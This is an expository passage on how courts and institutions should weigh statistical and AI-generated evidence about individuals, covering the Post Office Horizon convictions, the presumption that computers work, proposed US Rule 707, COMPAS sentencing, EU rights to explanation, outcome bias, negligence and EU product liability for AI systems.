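David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, asked instead what the evidence would have been if the claim had been false. If another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness would probably have said so, but the traffic figures would have been the same. They call evidence "sensitive" if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. This differs from a diagnostic system's sensitivity, which is the share of ill people it detects. They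 also explain why a court should care about this property. Suppose admission to the rodeo costs $20 and the organiser can recover $20 from everyone in the seats. A spectator who paid for admission would pay $40 in total, while one who climbed the fence would pay only $20, so the law would reward climbing the fence.

The counterfactual test seems too strict as a general rule about what people may believe. In an example from Ernest Sosa, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes a minute later that it is in the basement. She would believe this even if the bag had caught on something, yet her belief seems well founded. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher can accept this, because their argument about incentives concerns when a court should hold someone liable.

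It also matters whom a decision serves, which may be why average rates seem acceptable at the clinic but not at the rodeo. Sending home a cleared patient with a 0.21% risk is in her own interest as far as anyone can tell, because the alternative is an invasive test she almost certainly doesn't need. The spectator who paid gains nothing from a rule that makes him pay again.

Frederick Schauer and others reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A court believes the witness only because people with a good view of a bus usually get its colour right, which is a statistic about other people on other nights. That is true, but the witness's record measures how closely his reports follow the facts, while the company's share of the traffic measures how common its buses are.

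The screening example contains both kinds of evidence. The 2% rate of illness among people screened is like the traffic figures, and a patient's scan is like the witness. A clinician who ignored the 2% because it isn't about this patient would badly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient is ill. General statistics therefore belong in the calculation even when they shouldn't decide a case by themselves.

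### Models that use detailed facts about a person

Developers sometimes answer these objections by pointing out that their model uses hundreds of facts about each person. Whether this helps depends on the kind of facts. Suppose a benefits office can choose between two models for identifying claimants who have under-declared their income. One uses age, neighbourhood, family size and 500 similar details. The other compares a claimant's declared income with the payments into her bank account. Of the people each model flags, 60% have under-declared.

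The two flags are equally accurate, but the objections apply mainly to the one based on age and neighbourhood. An honest claimant of the same age in the same neighbourhood would have received the same flag. The other flag is based on payments into her account, which undeclared earnings cause and which would probably be absent if she had been honest. She can also challenge that flag, for instance by showing that a payment was a loan from her sister. Her address gives her no similar way to challenge the neighbourhood flag, because it is correct.

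By this standard, the screening system's evidence is individual, since disease changes what appears on a scan and most healthy people don't get a flag. It is still fairly weak, because nearly three-quarters of flags are wrong. The counterfactual test can also give a different result for one patient than the error rates suggest. If a flag comes from an old scar, for example, the patient would have received it whether or not she was ill.

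Forecasts are harder to fit into either account. A prisoner's past convictions are the same whether or not he will reoffend after his release. Much the same is true of a judge's personal impression of him, so a strict counterfactual test would exclude nearly all forecasts, human or automated. Thomson's account would allow more of them, because a fact such as an untreated addiction may help cause a later offence. The argument about incentives also applies to some forecasts more than others. A credit score based on payment history rewards people who pay their debts, but nobody can improve a risk score by changing his age at first arrest.

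### Who has to justify the claim

Mukundan and colleagues accept that evidence about other people can inform a forecast about one person, but note that someone whose recorded details look typical can still differ in ways nobody recorded. They are concerned that when her opportunities depend on other people's histories, her own conduct and capacity to change can count for less than her category. They argue that dignity requires an institution to take her seriously as an individual, and that respecting her autonomy requires giving her a real opportunity to challenge its description of her and present evidence.

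Mukundan and colleagues conclude from this that the institution must support its claim and that the person shouldn't have to disprove it. Their legal basis is *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. The court required that state interference with privacy be lawful, have a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Mukundan and colleagues extend the judgment by arguing that a benefit can't count in a measure's favour if it depends on an unsupported claim about someone. They would also apply this reasoning to private companies that provide important services.

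The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose an employer infers from an applicant's job history that she lacks diligence. She accepts that the history is accurate, so a right to correct her records won't help her. No record can settle whether she is diligent, so she loses if she has to prove that she is, and the employer loses if it has to support its inference.

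If a lender refuses an applicant because 20% of borrowers with similar records default, it must show that the rate is accurate, that the similarities are relevant and that a 20% risk is a fair reason to refuse. The lender has to justify only the claim it used, so it can't object that nobody can prove this particular applicant would default.

The dignity argument is less persuasive as an objection to statistics in general. A manager who rejects an applicant on a hunch also judges her by people he has met before, and she may be unable to find out who they were or what he concluded from them. Mukundan and colleagues would hold him to the same standard.

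### From "the system generally works" to "this record is right"

The British Post Office made this inference against hundreds of people. From 1999, Fujitsu supplied its branches with an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* counts more than 700 convictions of sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015. Clapton's *When Computer Says No* (2024) gives a figure of more than 900 wrongful prosecutions and quotes the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible wrongful convictions, as calling the affair the most widespread miscarriage of justice it had ever seen.

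At the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, the prosecution argued that Horizon had to be fairly robust to work across the Post Office's network. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The prosecution's premise could have been true without supporting its conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that Horizon produces a million branch accounts and creates a false shortfall in 100 of them, so 99.99% of the accounts are free of false shortfalls. If theft by sub-postmasters causes another 100 shortfalls, half of the 200 shortfalls are false. The Post Office started with the shortfalls, where the software's errors were concentrated, rather than prosecuting people at random from the million accounts, so Horizon's overall accuracy was weak evidence that a given shortfall was real.

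In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability at the end of a case that more than 500 sub-postmasters had brought against the Post Office. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes his conclusion that software errors could have affected the accounts. He also found that errors had caused apparent shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data remotely. Either fact would have given a court reason to ask for evidence about the particular shortfall. Similar complaints from many sub-postmasters who had never met also suggested a common cause, whereas a single complaint might have been an excuse.

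### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for defendants to raise these doubts. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement unnecessary, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it.

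A defendant can rebut the presumption that computers are reliable. The Expert Witness Institute explains that if someone shows the software may not have been working correctly, the other side must prove that it was. But sub-postmasters saw only their own branch's terminals and accounts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the error logs and the software. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* describes the challenge as often insurmountable when a substantial institution runs the system.

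In *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) explains that the law presumes many things, such as that a contract is genuine. He argues that a presumption starts to cause miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic or if nobody can realistically rebut it. Sub-postmasters could not realistically rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, and that presumption could be unrealistic for complex software that nobody has tested thoroughly.

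The presumption has a further problem for AI systems, because a court that presumes a system was working correctly still can't know from that whether a particular decision was right. The screening system wrongly flags 490 healthy people without any malfunction, since it makes a certain number of mistakes even when it works as its developers intended.

The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views by April 2025 on changing the presumption. Ministers wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. In its press release, the government also expressed concern that having to prove that every device works could delay cases of rape and serious sexual offences, in which prosecutors often use digital evidence.

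The distinction between generating and recording is sensible, since few people dispute that a phone displays the text messages it received. It will sometimes be hard to apply. For example, a phone's record of its location is partly a calculation. A Horizon shortfall should count as generated, because the software calculated how much the branch ought to have had. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, wants prosecutors and developers to bear the burden of proving that such systems are reliable. Thimbleby (2025) argues in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* that developers also need to be regulated.

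The presumption appears to remain in force. In September 2026, the government's web page still described the exercise as a closed call for evidence, and the Labour government that began it had left office.

### The proposed American rule on AI evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires the side offering expert testimony to show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. An expert who uses an AI system must also show that the system is reliable.

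The gap appears when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No federal rule squarely prevents this testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal courts, was concerned about facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely pressed a button.

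The committee therefore proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. After public comments, it revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, a category many commenters had thought too broad. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would require notice to the other side. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

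The committee's draft notes for judges are more useful than the general standard. A court would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators had examined it. It would also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but an expert could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate. This is close to the view that validation can justify relying on an unexplained output, with the burden on whoever wants to use it.

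If a rule like this had governed the Horizon trials, the Post Office would have had to show that the system was reliable and had worked reliably for the branch in question, and a sub-postmaster wouldn't have needed to find the bug.

The title of Bellin's article indicates that he looks instead to the rule against hearsay for a solution. Under this rule, courts generally exclude a statement that someone made outside court when a party offers it to prove that the statement is true. The committee doubts that the rule applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

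Rule 707 may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who met the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from the output of ordinary software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Some commenters thought the problem was too rare to need a rule, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it was already occurring.

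### Group risk scores in sentencing

A sentencing judge doesn't have to follow the rules of evidence that apply at trial, so risk scores can be introduced more easily. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, the trial judge mentioned this at sentencing, and Loomis received six years in prison.

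Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on other offenders denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected both arguments. It noted that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score. It also held that a judge may consider a score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

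The court required every COMPAS score to come with written warnings to judges that the method was secret, that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, and that nobody had completed a study validating it on Wisconsin's population. Judges also had to be warned that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk individual.

These warnings are accurate, but a judge can't learn from them how much weight to give the score. The limit on its use is also hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can repeat the hearing to test that claim. Loomis could check whether the system had the right facts about him, but he couldn't check whether its results applied to people like him in Wisconsin, because the evidence didn't exist. The second check was probably more important,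 since a score can be wrong for a whole population even if every answer on the form is right.

### Rights to review and explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

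The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a credit score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender wouldn't have known how the score was calculated.

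This test is more realistic than checking only whether a person took the final step. Mukundan and colleagues similarly want institutions to examine advisory scores that materially shape how they treat people. But "draws strongly" is open to dispute. A bank that rejects 98% of applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, while a judge who mentions a score among ten other reasons may not.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what someone can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It could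 be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

This kind of explanation helps her find errors in her data. If she learns that an income of €2,000 would have led to approval, and the company has recorded her €2,400 salary as €240, she knows what to dispute. She doesn't learn whether the model works for people with irregular incomes like hers. She needs the validation results for that, and the ruling doesn't clearly entitle her to them.

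Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an institution relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions in which humans take a real part. The listed uses include hiring, credit and public benefits. A medical device like the screening system would normally fall outside Article 86 because it would be high-risk under a different provision. The EU has postponed the main duties for the listed uses until December 2027, so it is doubtful how much anyone can use Article 86 before then.

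### What a useful appeal examines

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer only confirms what the system's output was. Mukundan and colleagues would require a reviewer who can examine the evidence, disregard an output the evidence doesn't support, and correct the decision. Most of the useful appeals will concern the inputs, whether the case fits the conditions under which the system was validated, or facts the system never received.

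The inputs are usually the easiest to check. A reviewer can compare the name on a scan with the patient's record, or an applicant's recorded income with her payslips. The reviewer also has to ask who could have changed the data. Horizon's figures could look complete even when they omitted a change that Fujitsu had made remotely.

A case can fall outside the system's validated scope even when its inputs are correct. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen when forensic experts compare a suspect's voice with a recording linked to a crime. The system produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed features are if the suspect is the speaker than if someone else is. To calculate it, the expert uses recordings of known speakers that match the case in conditions such as phone type, background noise and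 the speaker's health. If the expert overlooks a relevant condition, the ratio may be too high or too low, and the validation results don't apply to the case.

Suppose a suspect is one of 10,001 people who could have made a call, all equally likely before the comparison. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives him odds of 1,000 to 10,000, or about a 9% chance of being the caller. If the expert used clear recordings but the call was noisy, and the correct ratio was 50, the chance falls to about 0.5%. His lawyer can challenge the choice of recordings without understanding the neural network. She should also make sure that nobody mistakes a ratio of 1,000 for a 99.9% chance that he made the call.

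Facts that the system lacked are often the main reason to involve a person. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, observes that AI systems usually have difficulty when a case requires departing from a general pattern. A human driver who meets an unfamiliar road sign in a new country can stop and ask a pedestrian what it means. A job applicant can explain that she was out of work for two years because she was caring for a parent. Her explanation can show that the system compared her with the wrong people, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that such a fact doesn't automatically provide a new probability. The employer may then need to assess her in another way, such as with a validated work sample.

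At the screening clinic, the symptom that raises a cleared patient's risk to about 2.1% is a fact of this kind. It puts her just above the clinic's referral threshold, so her appeal should succeed. The original clearance could still have been justified, because the clinic may have had no way to know about the symptom.

Reviewers need reasons like these because they make mistakes too. The car buyers who overrode a language model's advice were wrong about two-thirds of the time. A reviewer who has no new information and no reason to doubt the inputs or the system's fit to the case should usually let the decision stand, unless the evidence was too weak to justify that decision.

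If a model always gives the same output for the same input, running it again on the same data isn't evidence that the output is correct, because it would repeat a wrong answer too. The repetition can confirm that the output came from this model and data. A language model's answers may vary between runs, which can reveal that its first answer was unstable. Agreement between runs is less informative. If the model misreads an ambiguous medical note nine times out of ten, ten runs will usually produce a large majority for the wrong answer.

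A new source of evidence can change the estimate. Suppose a cleared patient belongs to the group whose disease is harder to see on a scan, so her risk is 0.85%. If the clinic runs the system on her scan again and it clears her again, her risk is still 0.85%. Now suppose a specialist reads the scan without seeing the system's answer. In this group, the specialist finds half of the ill patients the system missed and clears 95% of the healthy patients. If the specialist also clears this patient, her risk falls to about 0.45%. A specialist who looked only at the system's output would add no new evidence, so her risk would stay at 0.85%.

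Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when an appeal succeeds, the institution may need to correct the records that came from the faulty inference and tell anyone who received them, as well as change the decision. A credit score, for example, may already have reached other lenders.

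## Blame and compensation when a justified decision turns out wrong

An appeal is of little use to a missed patient once she has symptoms. The clinic can start her treatment, but it can't undo the months of delay. She may ask whether anyone was at fault and who will pay for the harm. These are separate questions, because people sometimes owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

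In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision more highly if they read that the man survived than if they read that he died. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern across five studies of medical decisions and gambles. The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the outcome gave them no reason to think his reasoning was better or worse, and when asked, they said that outcomes shouldn't count.

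Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first of these experiments in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), with 692 people who each read about only one outcome. On average, those who read about a success rated the decision about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than those who read about a death. With a gap that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the success would give the higher rating about 70% of the time.

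Experts, too, can judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which a patient had been injured. They wrote two versions of each case, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. This matters for compensation because courts rely on such reviewers to say whether a doctor acted reasonably.

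A bad outcome can be evidence of a mistake if the reviewer doesn't know everything that happened. Suppose staff carelessly skip an identity check for 1% of cleared patients, and these patients have a 2% risk of being ill, compared with 0.2% for the rest. If a cleared patient turns out to be ill, the chance that staff skipped her check rises from 1% to about 9%. The clinic should therefore investigate without assuming carelessness. If the investigation shows that staff did the check, the outcome is no longer evidence that they skipped it.

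### Reactions to errors by algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people are especially quick to give up on algorithms. In several experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do and chose whether to earn money from the accuracy of a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

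Later experiments showed that this reaction depends on the circumstances. In 2018, the same researchers found that more people chose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. In one experiment, the share rose from just under half to about 70%, even when people could make only tiny adjustments. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people without special expertise gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those people had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so this result is compatible with the earlier ones.

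In three studies with 1,153 people, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) found that participants heavily blamed both the developers and the users of AI systems that caused harm. Blame for developers depended mostly on whether the decision seemed unfair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Simple explanations from the system didn't affect blame unless they revealed discrimination, which increased blame for both groups. A hospital therefore probably won't escape blame for a serious error just because its system provides explanations.

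### How mock jurors judge doctors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's dosage recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. These results suggest that fear of a lawsuit gives doctors little reason to avoid AI advice altogether.

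In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| | No AI system | The system missed it too | The system had flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

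A radiologist who disagreed with a correct system fared much worse than one who shared its mistake. The small differences between the first two columns could be due to chance, so the system's agreement gave the radiologist no clear protection. Participants who also learned how often the system was wrong tended to be more lenient.

Neither experiment measures outcome bias directly, because every patient came to harm. The participants also read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses, legal instructions and discussion of a real trial. Judging a radiologist more harshly for ignoring a flag can also be reasonable, since the flag was evidence she had at the time.

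But a trial can make even sound decisions to dismiss flags look bad. Suppose a radiologist examines the screening system's flags and dismisses 250 of them. Of these patients, 246 are healthy and 4 are ill. Their risk was 1.6%, below the 1.96% at which the clinic refers people, so her dismissals were justified. The 246 healthy patients avoided an invasive test and have no reason to sue. The 4 ill patients might sue, and each can show that the system was right and the radiologist was wrong. The jury would benefit from knowing that 73% of all flags are false, but would benefit more from knowing how rarely her dismissals are wrong.

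If clinicians expect blame for every missed illness and none for unneeded tests, they will order too many tests. Referring all 9,330 cleared patients would find the 20 who are ill and put 9,310 healthy people through the procedure. If one missed illness is as bad as 50 unneeded referrals, this policy would cause more than nine times the harm it prevents.

### Process, outcome and luck

Decision analysts separate the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, apply this distinction to doctors who use AI. They equate a clinician's diligence with the quality of her decision process, and point out that good decisions sometimes have bad outcomes. Her culpability then depends on whether she reached her decision reasonably and met the professional standard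 of care.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications, some of which argue that a doctor who can't explain an AI system's output has no defence in court. If she says that following the output seemed reasonable, the patient's lawyer can reply that the injury proves it wasn't, which is outcome bias. The doctor can respond with the system's validation results, her reasons for thinking they covered this patient, and whatever else she checked. Blackman and Veerapen compare the output to a clinical guideline, which doctors weigh together with everything else they know about the patient. They note that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

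Philosophers who write about moral luck question whether blame can be independent of the outcome. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams started the modern debate in 1976. Nagel pointed out that people blame a careless driver who kills a child far more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road, although only luck separates them. Zimmerman, who judges what a person ought to do by the available evidence, has argued that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. This seems the best account of the two drivers, since both took the same risk with the same disregard for others.

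Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, is a better comparison for a clinician who made a justified decision than either of these drivers. He will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which his passenger won't, and people would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on because he had driven carefully. Similarly, a clinician who sent home a patient whose condition was missed should see the patient, explain what happened and help arrange treatment, even if she deserves no blame. It would be strange if she left this to an uninvolved colleague.

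Agent-regret doesn't show that anyone owes money. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré came closer to showing that someone does in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He compared acting under uncertainty with placing a bet. People take the credit and the profit when their choices turn out well, so it is fair that they bear the losses when they don't, provided they can expect to win more than they lose. A supplier that earns money on all 10,000 scans, partly because the system finds 180 ill people, fits this description. But the patient also took a chance when she agreed to screening, and on the evidence it was a good one for her too. Honoré's argument therefore supports sharing the loss at least as well as placing all of it on the supplier.

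### Negligence

Negligence law mostly judges conduct by what was reasonable at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. A patient who sues over a bad outcome must also show that the defendant fell below that standard and that this failure caused her injury.

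In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men had been paralysed in 1947 after a hospital gave them spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had apparently seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew at the time that this could happen. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". The court found that the hospital and its staff had not been negligent, so the men received no compensation.

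The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for reasonable care in 1947. If $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the harm, a person is negligent if he omits the precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

Courts seldom calculate this literally, but it matches how the clinic reasons when it counts an unneeded referral as 1 and a missed illness as 50. For an average cleared patient, $P \times L$ is about 0.11, so sending her home isn't negligent. For a cleared patient who reports the symptom that raises her risk to 2.1%, it is about 1.05. A clinician who never asked about symptoms might be negligent in that case. One who asked and judged the risk slightly under the threshold probably wouldn't be, since reasonable clinicians could disagree about such a small difference.

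Following a validated system therefore helps a clinician's defence but does not guarantee its success. It is good evidence of reasonable care if the validation covered patients like this one and the clinician had no reason to doubt the output. A lawyer quoted by Blackman and Veerapen would hold a doctor liable for following a wrong prediction only if the reasons for departing from it were sufficiently obvious to a professional. Likewise, a doctor who departs from the system is negligent only if doing so was unreasonable given what she knew. Her reasons will be easier to defend if she wrote them down before anyone knew the outcome.

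The standard can also change as systems improve. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a screening system misses 20 patients where a radiologist alone misses 40, a clinic that refuses to use it may one day have to justify that decision.

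Managers can also be negligent in how they set the system up. Eight of the 20 missed patients belong to the group whose disease is harder to see on a scan. If the managers knew this and a specialist could have found most of these patients at reasonable cost, a court could blame the managers for not arranging second readings, even though each clinician followed the clinic's policy correctly.

### When a justified decision still creates a duty to pay

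*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, separates fault from compensation especially clearly. A violent storm arose while a steamship was unloading. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, since casting off could have lost the ship. It still made the shipowner pay, because he had saved his property at the dock owner's expense.

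A patient can therefore ask for compensation without accusing anyone of a bad decision. The dispute about whether the clinic "wronged" the patients it missed also matters less in practice, since a law can require payment on either view.

*Vincent* doesn't settle what the screening clinic owes, though. The shipowner sacrificed someone else's dock for his own benefit, whereas the clinic sent patients home partly to spare them an invasive test, and it didn't cause their disease. Lawmakers need a further reason to make the clinic or the supplier pay, such as that party's ability to spread the cost or reduce the number of errors.

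### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries that their defective products cause, even when they are not at fault. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It will apply to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. An older directive, from 1985, continues to govern earlier products.

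A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the product, not the maker's conduct, so a manufacturer that tested its system thoroughly can still be liable. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's introduction, they judge safety by what the public at large is entitled to expect, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

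Liability without fault therefore does not cover every error. The supplier of the screening system can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a test to find every illness, and that the system detects 90% of cases, as promised. The patient can point out that if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, the court must consider its failure to do so. A screening system arguably has such a purpose, but the failure is only one of the circumstances that the court weighs. A screening system can also miss a faint tumour when it is working as well as any such system can, whereas a smoke alarm that does not sound in a smoke-filled room has usually malfunctioned.

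Patients whose disease is harder to see have a stronger claim, because the system detects only 60% of ill people in their group and the 90% figure for all patients does not show this. The supplier would also find it hard to defend an update that reduced the system's sensitivity, because a manufacturer remains responsible for updates within its control. If a clinician's mistake contributed to the same injury, the patient can still claim the full amount from the supplier of a defective system.

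The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as its validation results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the supplier fails to disclose this evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. The court must also presume the causal link if the defect typically causes that kind of damage.

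A further presumption covers complex technology. If the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to her injury, even after the disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or how its workings make proof difficult. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. Sub-postmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures faced the opposite presumption, that the computer system was working properly.

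The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer that never read the relevant research isn't protected. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest.

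The defence wouldn't help the supplier much with the 20 missed patients. It depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have known which patients the system would miss. If a 10% miss rate is a defect, the supplier knew about it, because it printed the rate in the manual. Testing enough members of the group would also have revealed the poor results for that group. The supplier's better argument is that a 10% miss rate isn't a defect.

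If that argument succeeds and the clinic wasn't negligent, the patient loses both claims. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy unless the victim also suffers a kind of damage it covers. Someone who loses a loan because of a wrong credit score would have to rely on other laws.

### Certification as protection from lawsuits

Some people have proposed protecting companies from some or all lawsuits if an independent body has certified their AI systems. California considered this in Senate Bill 813. The March 2025 version of the bill would have had the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

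Supporters argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that developers needed legal clarity. Protection would also have given companies a reason to submit to a voluntary audit. Another argument comes from the experiments on outcome bias. A jury that sees an injured person may conclude that the decision to release the system must have been careless, whereas a certifier judges the system before anyone knows whom it will harm.

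The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected that immunity makes injured people bear losses they aren't responsible for, and weakens everyone else's reason to be careful. They gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still puts cars using it on the road, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have claimed compensation from the company or the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

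For the screening system, the protection would apply in the cases where patients most need compensation. A certifier that approves a system with 90% sensitivity accepts in advance that it will miss about 20 patients per 10,000. Those misses would not breach the certified standard, so the patients would receive no compensation for expected errors.

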